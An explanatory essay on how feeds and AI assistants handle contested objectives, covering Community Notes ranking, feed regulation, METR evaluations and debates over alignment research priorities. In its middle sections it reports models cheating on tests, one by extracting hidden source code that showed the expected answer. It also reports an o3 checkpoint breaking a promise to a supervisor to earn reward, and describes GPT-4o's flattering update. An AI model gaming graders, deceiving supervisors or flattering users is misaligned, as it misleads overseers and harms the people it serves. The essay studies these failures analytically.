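Bridging-based ranking favours content that people on different sides approve of, so a large group cannot win just by outnumbering a small one. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X, where users write notes adding context to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X shows a note publicly only if it has support across political divides, and credits Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) with extending bridging to ranking in general.

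The system predicts each person's rating of each note, from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general level of all ratings and iᵤ is how generous this rater tends to be. The rater's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's is fₙ, so their product is high when the two match. The remaining approval, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness. The system infers viewpoints from who agrees with whom, without being told who is on the left or the right. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note counts as helpful if iₙ is at least 0.40 and as unhelpful if it is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings.

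Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of 1 and 10 have a viewpoint of −1. They are all equally generous, so iᵤ is 0, and μ is 0.3. Two notes get these ratings:

| | Average from the 90 | Average from the 10 | Overall average | Viewpoint (fₙ) | Helpfulness (iₙ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Note B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Note A has the higher average, but the formula attributes most of its support to the raters' viewpoint. X would publish only note B.

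The real calculation also penalises large values, and penalises helpfulness five times as heavily as viewpoint. When either could explain the ratings, the system tends to attribute them to viewpoint. This makes it harder for a few friends to push a note through, but it also delays good notes, and a correction does little for people who have already seen the post. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) examined 529,847 notes that met every other main requirement but fell short of 0.40. About a third of them, 178,783, had good enough ratings to pass but too few raters.

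Coordinated groups can also try to cheat the system, which infers viewpoints from past ratings. Members of one side could spend months rating like the other side and then all approve the same note. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists X's defences, which include looking for groups of people who rate together and waiting for extra ratings on promising notes.

Better engineering might fix much of this, but it would not answer the most serious objection, that approval from both sides is not the same as truth or justice. If one side refuses to accept a correct note, the note stays hidden. A feed that ranked posts by cross-party approval in the United States in 1850 would have buried arguments against slavery. The results also depend on which divide is being bridged. X's version places everyone on a single line, though the company expects to add dimensions as its data grow. A post that pleases both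 Republicans and Democrats could still offend most people under 25, and the formula might not detect that.

### Letting users choose

People who want different things could each have a different feed. Bluesky lets users subscribe to rankings that other people have written, and Mastodon lets them join servers with different rules. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* gives two reasons why one central policy serves people badly. Some users never want to see misinformation, while others want to know what their relatives are reading so they can discuss it with them. Platforms have also removed posts as hate speech when members of minority groups quoted racist abuse to condemn it.

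User choice avoids the voting cycle, because supporters of accuracy, civility and open reach can each have their first choice. It works less well when one person's choice affects another. The woman who slipped in the supermarket gains nothing from hiding the video in her own feed. Users may also choose something that harms them. Stray and colleagues ask whether a company that can tell someone has an eating disorder should refuse that person's request for dieting videos, if research shows that such videos lead to bad outcomes.

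Most people may never change the settings. Stray and colleagues cite research in which fake controls made users more satisfied, and other research in which users did not notice large effects from real controls. A company could therefore offer choice without giving people much power, and whoever picks the default would still decide what most of them see. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, makes a related complaint about a proposed EU consumer law in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness, But Still Want Users To Do the Work* (2026).

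AI could make choosing easier by letting users describe the feed they want in a sentence, but the results depend on the wording. Ghasemian and colleagues gave three AI models the viewing histories of 97 Americans and asked them to reorder YouTube's suggestions. When the models were told only to match each person's interests, they found more relevant videos but narrowed the range of political views. Two of the three also moved up conspiratorial or extreme videos for people who had watched such videos before.

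A second instruction told the models to broaden the range of views and move problematic videos down. Far fewer problematic videos then appeared near the top, and the results were still more relevant than YouTube's order. That looks like an improvement for nearly everyone, although the participants never saw the new lists, so they could not say whether they liked them. Some people would object to an AI model judging which political videos are extreme, particularly when 38 per cent of its flags are wrong.

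### Ranking by a person's own values

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes a more structured way to choose. It uses a list of 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged them in a circle with compatible values close together and conflicting ones opposite. Caring for others, for instance, conflicts with personal achievement. A language model labels the values each post expresses, the user gives each value a weight, and the system ranks posts by the weighted total.

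Someone who gives caring more weight than achievement might therefore see a post about volunteering above one about a promotion.

The researchers tested the method on people's own X feeds in two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants. In the first, they took each person's weights from a questionnaire about their values. In the second, people set the weights themselves and watched the feed change. Participants then saw the new and ordinary feeds side by side, unlabelled, and could tell them apart. They became less able to do so as they adjusted more values at once, though the decline levelled off.

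The order of posts in the new feeds had almost no relation to the old order. Across 188 new feeds, the average correlation with the old order was 0.06, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. Two posts picked at random would appear in the same order in both feeds only about 53 per cent of the time.

This is good evidence that people can express their values in a feed and recognise the result, but it is not evidence that they would be happier or better informed after six months of using it. A post can also express a value without serving it. For example, a false story about a sick child may express caring as strongly as a true one.

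The method can rank by anyone's values. The researchers acknowledge the danger that a government could set the weights for a whole population and give obedience the highest weight. They do not try to settle how platforms, communities and users should share control.

### Asking a panel of citizens

A company or a parliament could give the decision to a panel of randomly chosen people, who would hear from experts, discuss the question for several days and vote. Ireland did this with abortion, Pielke's example of a conflict over values. A panel of 99 citizens recommended changing the law in 2017, and voters approved a change in a referendum the following year.

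A panel has time that ordinary users lack. Its members could, for example, study what happened when researchers reduced hostile posts, and ask what the posters lost. They could still end up in a voting cycle, though discussion might make that less likely if it led them to see the choice as a matter of degree, such as how strongly to demote insults.

The main objection is that a small panel has a weak claim to speak for everyone. If 1 per cent of users belong to a persecuted minority, a random panel of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of including none of them. Organisers can reserve places, but then they have to decide which groups count. They also choose the experts and write the question. The same 100 people could reach different conclusions if asked "When may the company limit lawful speech?" instead of "How should the feed reduce abuse?" For a service used in 150 countries, it's also unclear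 which countries' citizens should take part.

### What the law decides

In the United States, the Constitution limits what a government can demand of a feed. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, argued that the laws violated the companies' freedom of speech. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But a majority said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts by its own standards, and that a state cannot interfere just to get a better balance of views. The court did not decide how far this protects a feed that responds only to users' behaviour.

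That gap matters for children. California's SB 976 bars platforms from sending minors feeds based on their past behaviour unless a parent consents. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law in August 2026. He called a personalised feed "merely a mirror" of users' own perceived interests. A platform promotes cat videos because it predicts that a user will watch them, not because its directors think cats are good. Removing posts about self-harm, by contrast, is a moral judgement and can count as expression.

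The mirror is a poor comparison in one respect, because the company still chooses how many likes a reply is worth. On Davila's reasoning, a feed designed to promote constructive posts would have a better claim to protection than one designed to get clicks, because promoting constructive posts is a moral choice. The ruling could therefore make it easier for states to restrict feeds that express no values than to require better ones.

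Davila later refused a second request to pause the law (Law360, *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*). Meta, which has an obvious commercial interest, says the restrictions would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable" to minors (MediaPost, *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations*, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, has told the appeals court that the law also violates teenagers' own right to receive speech (Mackey, *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, 2026).

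Other courts have also sided with states. In October 2026, a federal appeals court let Florida enforce its law banning accounts for children under 14 and requiring parental consent for 14- and 15-year-olds (White, 2026, *Florida wins key ruling allowing it to enforce a law*). The judges thought the law probably treated all content alike and did not restrict much more speech than it needed to. The same court rejected a challenge to Georgia's law on under-16s (Reason, 2026, *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law*). Ohio won a similar case in June. An article on the Techdirt blog complained that the Ohio judges relied on selected horror stories and ignored evidence that social media's effects on children are mixed.

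From January 2027, New York's rules will stop platforms from showing children feeds based on their earlier likes and from sending them notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. Because adults will have to prove their age to keep scrolling (Vielkind, 2026, *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*), the rules will affect adults' privacy as well as children's.

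The European Union regulates how companies make decisions about feeds, for adults as well as children. Under its Digital Services Act, platforms have to explain the main criteria their recommender systems use. The largest platforms must also offer at least one feed that isn't based on a profile of the user, assess the risks their systems create for users and society, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks.

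In practice, the European Commission has to judge which risks matter and what counts as reasonable. On 6 November 2026 it published a preliminary finding that TikTok had not done enough about "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches videos about sadness or body image is shown more and more of them (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). This followed findings in February about addictive design and in July about protecting minors (Isola, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, 2026). The Commission has made similar preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram (Stanciuc, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, 2026).

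TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", and could face a fine of up to 6 per cent of its parent company's worldwide turnover (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). Part of this dispute is factual. Ghasemian and colleagues cite recent audits of YouTube that found no rabbit holes leading to extremism, but those audits provide little evidence about body image on TikTok.

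The Commission proposed two more laws in late 2026, and neither is yet in force. The Digital Fairness Act would let consumers turn off addictive features (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The KIDS Act would bar under-13s from social media and let older children have limited accounts, with an hour of screen time a day, until they are 15. It would also make the largest platforms prove that their services are safe for children, instead of leaving regulators to prove them harmful (Xinhua, *EU proposes social media ban for children under 13*, 2026).

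### Does a procedure only move the dispute?

People can still disagree about how to apply each of these methods. Bridging requires a definition of the two sides, user choice requires a default, and a panel requires a question. Legislators who agree to protect children still have to pick an age. Days before the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, its expert panel favoured 13 and France favoured 15, according to *The Commission unveils its EU Kids Act on Thursday* (Stanciuc, 2026). The proposal used both ages, for different restrictions. That compromise might satisfy people who disagreed about the age, but it doesn't address the objection of a 12-year-old who thinks the ban itself is wrong.

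People also judge a procedure by the results they expect from it. In the voting example, a supporter of open reach who understood the cycle would insist on holding the vote between accuracy and civility first. A religious group that makes up 2 per cent of users can expect to lose nearly every vote about jokes that mock its faith, so it has little reason to accept majority rule on that subject. It might accept bridging, which gives small groups more influence, but the comedians might not.

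Even so, agreeing on a procedure is often easier than agreeing on a goal, because a procedure covers thousands of posts and most people can't predict how many of those decisions will go their way. Someone who loses one decision may expect to win a later one. It also helps to use different procedures for different questions. A user can decide alone how much football to see, but the woman in the supermarket needs a rule that binds other people.

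An accepted procedure also gives engineers something definite to improve. *Needs More Ratings* proposes publishing some notes sooner by checking them against notes that X has already published. If the method works, Republicans and Democrats who accept Community Notes will get useful corrections earlier without having to agree about politics. Someone who thinks a true note should appear even when one side hates it would still object to how Community Notes decides, even if it decided faster.

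## Are AI assistants more like cars or like feeds?

People use general-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for very different tasks. The same person might ask for help fixing a program and for advice about a troubled marriage. Almost everyone would agree on whether the program works, but they would agree less on whether the marriage advice is good, and no software can check it.

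| Task | Do people agree on what a good result is? | Can software check the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Yes | Yes, if the proof is in a formal language |
| Repairing a program | Mostly | Mostly, by running tests |
| Designing a useful test of an AI model | Mostly | No |
| Writing a political post that gets many replies | No | Yes |
| Advising someone whether to quit a job | Partly | No |
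| Keeping a lonely person company | Partly | No |
| Deciding whether a country should admit more refugees | No | No |

### Work that a computer can check

Developers can train a model to program by giving it a problem, running its code against a set of tests, and rewarding it only if every test passes. Nobody has to read the code, so the model can practise on far more problems than people could mark. Proof-checking software such as Lean provides a stricter check by verifying every step of a mathematical proof. A proof about a program can cover every possible input, not only the inputs that somebody thought to test.

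METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress on such work by timing skilled professionals on a set of tasks and then giving models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long professionals take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-4 (2023) a horizon of about three and a half minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) a horizon of more than five hours. It also estimates that horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer and finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

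The speed of progress is more certain than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would mean a 10-hour horizon was really about 4 or 23 hours.

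The tasks are also more clearly defined than most jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they are self-contained and well specified, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee who knew nothing about the project could finish in two hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found its models do worse on real tasks from its own staff than on METR's original tasks.

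METR's latest report also covers tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But models are improving. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year ago.

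These tasks are hard to score but not especially contested, since METR's researchers presumably all want tests that reveal what a model can do. The gap therefore supports the rival explanation for the contrast between cars and feeds, that engineers make progress where they can measure success. It doesn't rule out other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and notes that AI companies have deliberately targeted both fields and can also check the answers automatically.

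### Passing the test without doing the job

A computer can check only what somebody has specified. Suppose a programmer wants software that sorts a list of names, and asks for a proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list would be useless, but the proof would be correct, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The programmer also needs to require that the output contains the same names as the input. Nobody would argue against that requirement, just as nobody would defend a reward function that scored a crash higher than staying parked.

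Models can also find flaws in a test that its designers missed. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it removed 15 and updated 53, in some cases because a model could easily get a high score without doing the work. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such cases.

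Cheating is visible only when the code that scores best differs from the code users want. Otherwise, a model that has learned to do what users want produces the same code as one that has learned to do whatever scores well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two by changing what models had learned about their grader, the automated process that scores their work in training.

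The researchers began with style choices that work equally well, such as single or double quotation marks around text in a program. They generated thousands of fake articles, memos and guides, and trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set. In one set, the grader preferred single quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership preferred double; the other set reversed these preferences. If each copy then used the style its documents said the grader preferred, the model was following the grader and not the company.

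Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each model was trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

The researchers then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against both users and OpenAI's leadership. Choices between users and leadership changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everyone. The evidence was mixed on two of the sets, and the researchers could not establish why.

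A further experiment involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then had to break the promise to complete its task. The table shows how often it did so:

| What the documents said | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
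| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents. The large difference therefore comes mainly from the second row, where the late version became honest once its documents described honesty as the way to score well. This suggests that rewarding honesty produces honest behaviour, but Højmark and colleagues warn that such honesty may not last when nobody is checking.

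The results do not show how often a finished product would behave this way, because these versions had no safety training. The researchers also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Even so, the study counts against the claim that better optimisation benefits nearly everyone when people agree on the objective. Users and developers both want an assistant that does the job they gave it and doesn't lie about it. In this experiment, more training made the model better at earning rewards but also more likely to deceive a supervisor to get them.

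In graduate school, Dragan had an intuition that choosing what to optimise is the harder question, and it grew into research on how machines can do what people want without unintended side effects. The difficulty started with robot arms, even though most people would agree on how one should hand them a cup of coffee. People disagree about what good personal advice is, but developers still have to choose a reward for it.

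### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the updated model approved of almost anything. The blog jasmi.news describes people getting cheerful replies when they tested it with absurd business ideas or asked whether it was fine to have stopped taking their medication.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

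Invented numbers can show how that happens. A user asks about a poor business plan. The main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 points and a flattering one 0.5. The honest answer has a 40 per cent chance of a thumbs-up and the flattering one has a 70 per cent chance. If a thumbs-up is worth half a point, the honest answer wins by 1.0 to 0.85. If it is worth two points, the flattering answer wins by 1.9 to 1.6. Feed designers face the same choice when they decide how much a reply should count.

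OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. The model did well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could block a release. It launched the model because the results from users were good, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

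OpenAI had made a mistake familiar from social media. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* criticises OpenAI for favouring immediate gratification over the risk of harm. As jasmi.news points out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called algorithmic feeds "the first at-scale misaligned AIs".

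An assistant could do more harm than a feed in one respect. It can write flattery for a particular person, using what it remembers about them, while a feed can only show posts that somebody has already written. OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made its flattery worse, but had no evidence that memory generally does so.

OpenAI also corrected its mistake much faster than Facebook did with the angry emoji. Nearly everyone agreed that a chatbot should not congratulate someone for stopping their medication, and OpenAI's rules already discouraged flattery. The extreme cases were therefore more like a self-driving car passing a school bus than a dispute over what a feed should show.

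The blog jasmi.news describes the episode as a conflict between OpenAI's commercial goals and safety, and between what people say they want from an assistant and what they reward with a thumbs-up. It argues that the episode was not a failure to control the model, since OpenAI could make it less flattering and soon did. Both conflicts probably mattered, but so did the lack of a good measure of flattery when OpenAI decided to release the update. OpenAI has since promised to add one and to block releases over concerns that it cannot fully quantify.

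A better measure would not settle how kind an assistant should be. Two people might show it the same weak business plan. One hopes to hear about every flaw before investing, while the other has already quit a job and needs the confidence to carry on. The question is even harder for companionship. Suppose a widower talks to an assistant for two hours every evening and says it is the best part of his day, but his daughter thinks it is the reason he no longer phones his friends. Even if engineers could predict exactly which replies would keep him talking, he and his daughter would still disagree about whether to use them.

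### Rules for disputed questions

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a mix of background values and explicit rules, which the company revises as it learns from public feedback and how people use its models. An update described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) put more emphasis on letting users customise a model and debate ideas freely, within limits meant to prevent real harm.

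On political questions, the Model Spec asks the model to "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum". The assistant should therefore help one person write a speech in favour of admitting more refugees and another write a speech against it. Both can accept this rule without agreeing about refugees, much as people who disagree about a feed may accept a procedure for ranking it.

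They may still disagree about how to apply the rule. If someone asks for an essay arguing that the moon landings were fake, one reader of the rule will think the assistant should help the user argue for an opinion, and another will think it should correct a false statement. OpenAI acknowledges that people could interpret the rule's wording in many ways.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of the public about such cases. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 requests to an assistant, which OpenAI had picked because the best answer might be a matter of opinion. Participants ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their choices. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and compared the two rankings.

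On average, people agreed with the AI model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and admitting uncertainty, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The average does not show how much participants agreed with each other. Suppose it means that a typical participant ranked 80 of every 100 pairs of answers in the same order as the AI model. If everyone agreed with the model on the same 80 pairs and disagreed on the other 20, the participants would all have the same views, and OpenAI could rewrite its rules to match. But if, on each pair, 80 per cent of participants agreed with the model, two participants picked at random would disagree with each other on about 32 per cent of pairs (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32), and no set of rules could satisfy everyone. OpenAI concentrated on preferences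 that participants shared and left the disagreements for later research.

Participants ranked real answers instead of endorsing general goals, but they saw each request separately and did not have to weigh one goal against another. For example, someone could approve of an erotic story without considering how the assistant would keep such stories from children. All participants also had to read English.

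OpenAI kept the final decision. It adopted some of the changes based on the responses, postponed others and rejected the rest, partly because of risks that participants could not have seen in a single conversation, such as people using the assistant for mass political persuasion. Those risks are a sensible reason to overrule a survey, but the participants never saw the final proposals, so they could not say whether OpenAI had understood them.

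The company also lets users choose a personality for their assistant, which would suit the two people with the same business plan. As with feeds, most people may keep the default, and one person's choice can affect others. For example, someone could set an assistant to be as persuasive as possible and have it write 10,000 messages to voters, who had no say in that setting.

Even a request for code can contain a disputed question. An employer might ask an assistant for a program that ranks job applicants. Tests can confirm that the program reads every CV and never crashes, but not that it ranks people fairly. According to jasmi.news, Amazon once trained such a system on the CVs of its existing employees, hoping to find competent people, and the system preferred men. Most people would call that a fault. They would agree less about whether the program should mark someone down for taking five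 years off to raise children, and the applicants are not there when the employer instructs the assistant.

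## Where can alignment research achieve most?

The people who could make a feed less hostile or an assistant less flattering could also work on controlling more powerful systems that don't exist yet. One way to choose is to ask how much harm each problem does, how tractable it is (how much of it a given amount of extra work would solve) and how neglected it is (how little others are doing about it). Disagreement about objectives affects all three.

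### The case for starting with feeds

In 2019 Vendrov and Nixon argued that aligning recommender systems with their users was one of the best causes for people with technical skills. They estimated that people spent 2.4 billion hours a day on services such as Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years of human life every year. If better recommendations improved that time by 1 per cent, the gain would be worth a million years of healthy life annually. They guessed that fewer than 100 people were working on this full time, and that 100 more would probably solve much of the problem within a few years.

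Vendrov and Nixon saw social media feeds as practice for aligning artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Both kinds of system have to learn from human feedback, understand goals that people express in words and resist manipulation. Feeds have billions of users, so researchers can find out quickly which ideas work. Vendrov and Nixon estimated that aligning recommenders would solve 1 to 10 per cent of the general alignment problem.

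To work out what this was worth, Vendrov and Nixon used figures from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. It put the scale of the risk from AI at 3 billion healthy life-years a year, and expected that doubling the $10 million then spent annually on the problem would reduce the risk by about 1 per cent. Vendrov and Nixon multiplied this 1 per cent by their own 1 to 10 per cent to get a reduction of 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, or 300,000 to 3 million life-years a year. By the same figures, spending another $10 million directly on general AI would be worth 30 million life-years a year.

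The multiplication is hard to justify. If aligning recommenders solved 10 per cent of the general problem, it should remove roughly 10 per cent of the risk, not 0.1 per cent. But then 100 people working on recommenders would do more for general AI than a similar number working on it directly, a surprising claim that needs much better evidence.

Vendrov and Nixon had little faith in their numbers either. They saw a 30 per cent chance that an error in their model badly undermined the analysis. Their estimate of a million life-years could be 100 times too high or too low, and the share of the general problem could be as low as 0.1 per cent or as high as 90. They also listed ways the work could backfire. Well-aligned feeds might lead people to trust more dangerous systems, and a company that learned to reduce anger could use the same methods to increase it.

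They thought that companies had not aligned their recommenders because the research was difficult and anyone could copy the results. Once somebody showed that aligned recommenders were practical and profitable, companies would rush to build them. A team of 10 to 30 people might make this happen three years sooner. Since companies would eventually have aligned their recommenders anyway, the team's work would be worth only those three years of benefit, or 3 million life-years at a million a year.

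One commenter objected that the problem was political, since the algorithms already did what their creators wanted. Facebook's history partly supports both views. The company acted on its research into the "angry" reaction but was reluctant to extend another change that might reduce engagement.

### When nobody knows whether a change will help

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the essay hadn't shown there was a major problem. As evidence that recommenders damaged relationships, thinking and politics, it linked only to two news articles, a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and a study of phones, which might be harmful for reasons unrelated to recommendations. Shah was not convinced that recommenders were harmless either.

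Shah argued that a change to a system with billions of users will have large effects, but that without a clear problem to fix, nobody can be confident those effects will be good. For example, if a company let people describe the feed they want in their own words, they might use this to find endless examples of their political opponents behaving badly, and become more polarized.

Suppose a change has a 55 per cent chance of doing some amount of good and a 45 per cent chance of doing the same amount of harm. Its average benefit is a tenth of what it would be if the change were certain to help. If a repair to a known fault has a 95 per cent chance of helping and a 5 per cent chance of doing equal harm, its average benefit is nine tenths of that of a certain improvement.

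Shah added that anyone whose main aim was to make general AI safe should do whatever helped most with that, which probably wouldn't be working on recommender systems. Many of the same skills are useful for both.

Vendrov and Nixon accepted the criticism of their evidence, adding a note to the essay in October 2021 that called the evidence for concrete harms "quite weak and speculative". They kept their main argument, which depended more on the benefits for general AI. In the discussion, the essay's defence was that some changes, such as ranking posts by what users would endorse on reflection, would probably help even if recommenders were not causing any particular harm.

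The evidence has since improved, thanks to trials of new rankings and the study of X users' values, which Stanford (2026) also reports. But knowing a change's effects doesn't always settle whether the change is good, as with the feed that added news.

### Separating control from the choice of goals

Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment team, wants to keep alignment research separate from such disputes. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI as aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. An assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its operator likes them is still aligned. Christiano leaves out the question of which goals are right, partly because broader definitions include less urgent problems that probably need quite different techniques.

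Shah also finds this a natural way to divide the problem, although it leaves out some failures that matter. Future of Life Institute's *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021* discusses an AI that presses a button believing it will bring happiness and sunshine, and instead launches nuclear weapons. The AI's intentions were fine, but Shah says people ultimately care about the result.

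*AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (Christiano, 2022) extends the argument to chatbots. If researchers solve the technical problem, developers will be able to decide whether their models write sexual content or give opinions on politics. Customers can then choose between products, and legislators can restrict them. Christiano has views on these questions but doesn't think it's an alignment researcher's job to promote them.

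Christiano worried that if companies held up bland, inoffensive chatbots as the great success of alignment, people who found them annoying might turn against the whole field. He feared this backlash could undermine work to prevent an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction, a risk he put at 10 to 20 per cent.

Research on honesty is an attempt to find an agreed objective within a contested one. People who want a speech for admitting refugees and people who want a speech against it can both benefit from this research, because neither group wants an assistant that invents evidence.

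Making AI easier to control could also help a few people gain power over everyone else. A commenter pointed out that only a few large companies might be able to build competitive models, and asked why researchers shouldn't build AI that serves humanity's overall values instead. Christiano replied that any technique that could do this could probably also serve the values of a smaller group. He argued that people who dislike how others would use AI should oppose those uses, or AI development itself, instead of hoping that nobody can control it. This is a good argument against leaving AI uncontrollable, but it relies on laws and institutions to stop people from misusing that control.

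The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* objects that Christiano's definition assumes an intention that is "known, clear, and uncontested". It compares training chatbots on human preferences to running focus groups, and argues that much alignment work is really product development. Casper, in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, shares Christiano's worry about a backlash but rejects a sharp division between work on existential safety and work on near-term applications.

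### What companies will pay for anyway

If alignment makes products better, companies have a reason to fund it. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, therefore argues that researchers should pay more attention to problems involving many people and many AI systems. Critch gave ten research areas scores out of 10 for how neglected they are and how much they help to prevent human extinction or something comparably bad. These are five of them:

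| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a user's preferences | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Keeping AI reliable in new conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Understanding how models work inside | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Combining many people's preferences | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Making AI accountable | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch calls his scores "entirely subjective". He reasons that a company can't sell an assistant that misunderstands its users or breaks down in new conditions, so it will pay to fix these faults. It has less reason to prevent harm to people who are not its customers. One section of the Future of Life Institute's interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, is about how extinction is most likely to come from such harms, which economists call externalities.

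Small risks also add up when many people use AI. Suppose people carry out a million operations with AI, any of which could cause a disaster. Critch calculates that each operation would have to be 99.99994 per cent safe to give even a 55 per cent chance of avoiding disaster.

Christiano replied that solving alignment for one user would help with these wider problems too. Companies and governments could use aligned AI, and systems representing different people could bargain with each other in markets or democracies. For the problems that remained, Christiano would try to improve the institutions directly, though he doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it.

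Critch answered that giving everyone a more powerful assistant would not necessarily make society healthier. Two neighbours arguing about a fence might each have a perfectly aligned assistant that can write a hundred legal letters a day. Both assistants could do exactly what their users want and send the court so many letters that it has no time for anyone else. Critch wants AI systems to fit into society, which includes being transparent and visibly fair to people other than their users.

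Critch and Christiano also disagree about what companies do with more reliable AI. Critch assumes that companies release a product once it is reliable enough, so better research mainly brings the release forward. Christiano suggests that companies weigh reliability against other qualities. Suppose a company releases an assistant when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 15. Without the research, it would release one that scores 7 for reliability and 8 for speed. If research raises reliability to 9, the company can release the assistant with a speed of 6, and users get a safer product.

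Critch seems right that companies will fix faults their customers can see. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days of users complaining. But customers may never notice that a model is honest only when it is rewarded for honesty, as the late version of o3 appeared to be. A company could sell such a model for years before anything went wrong. Some alignment problems between one user and one AI could therefore remain neglected even if companies spend heavily on the others.

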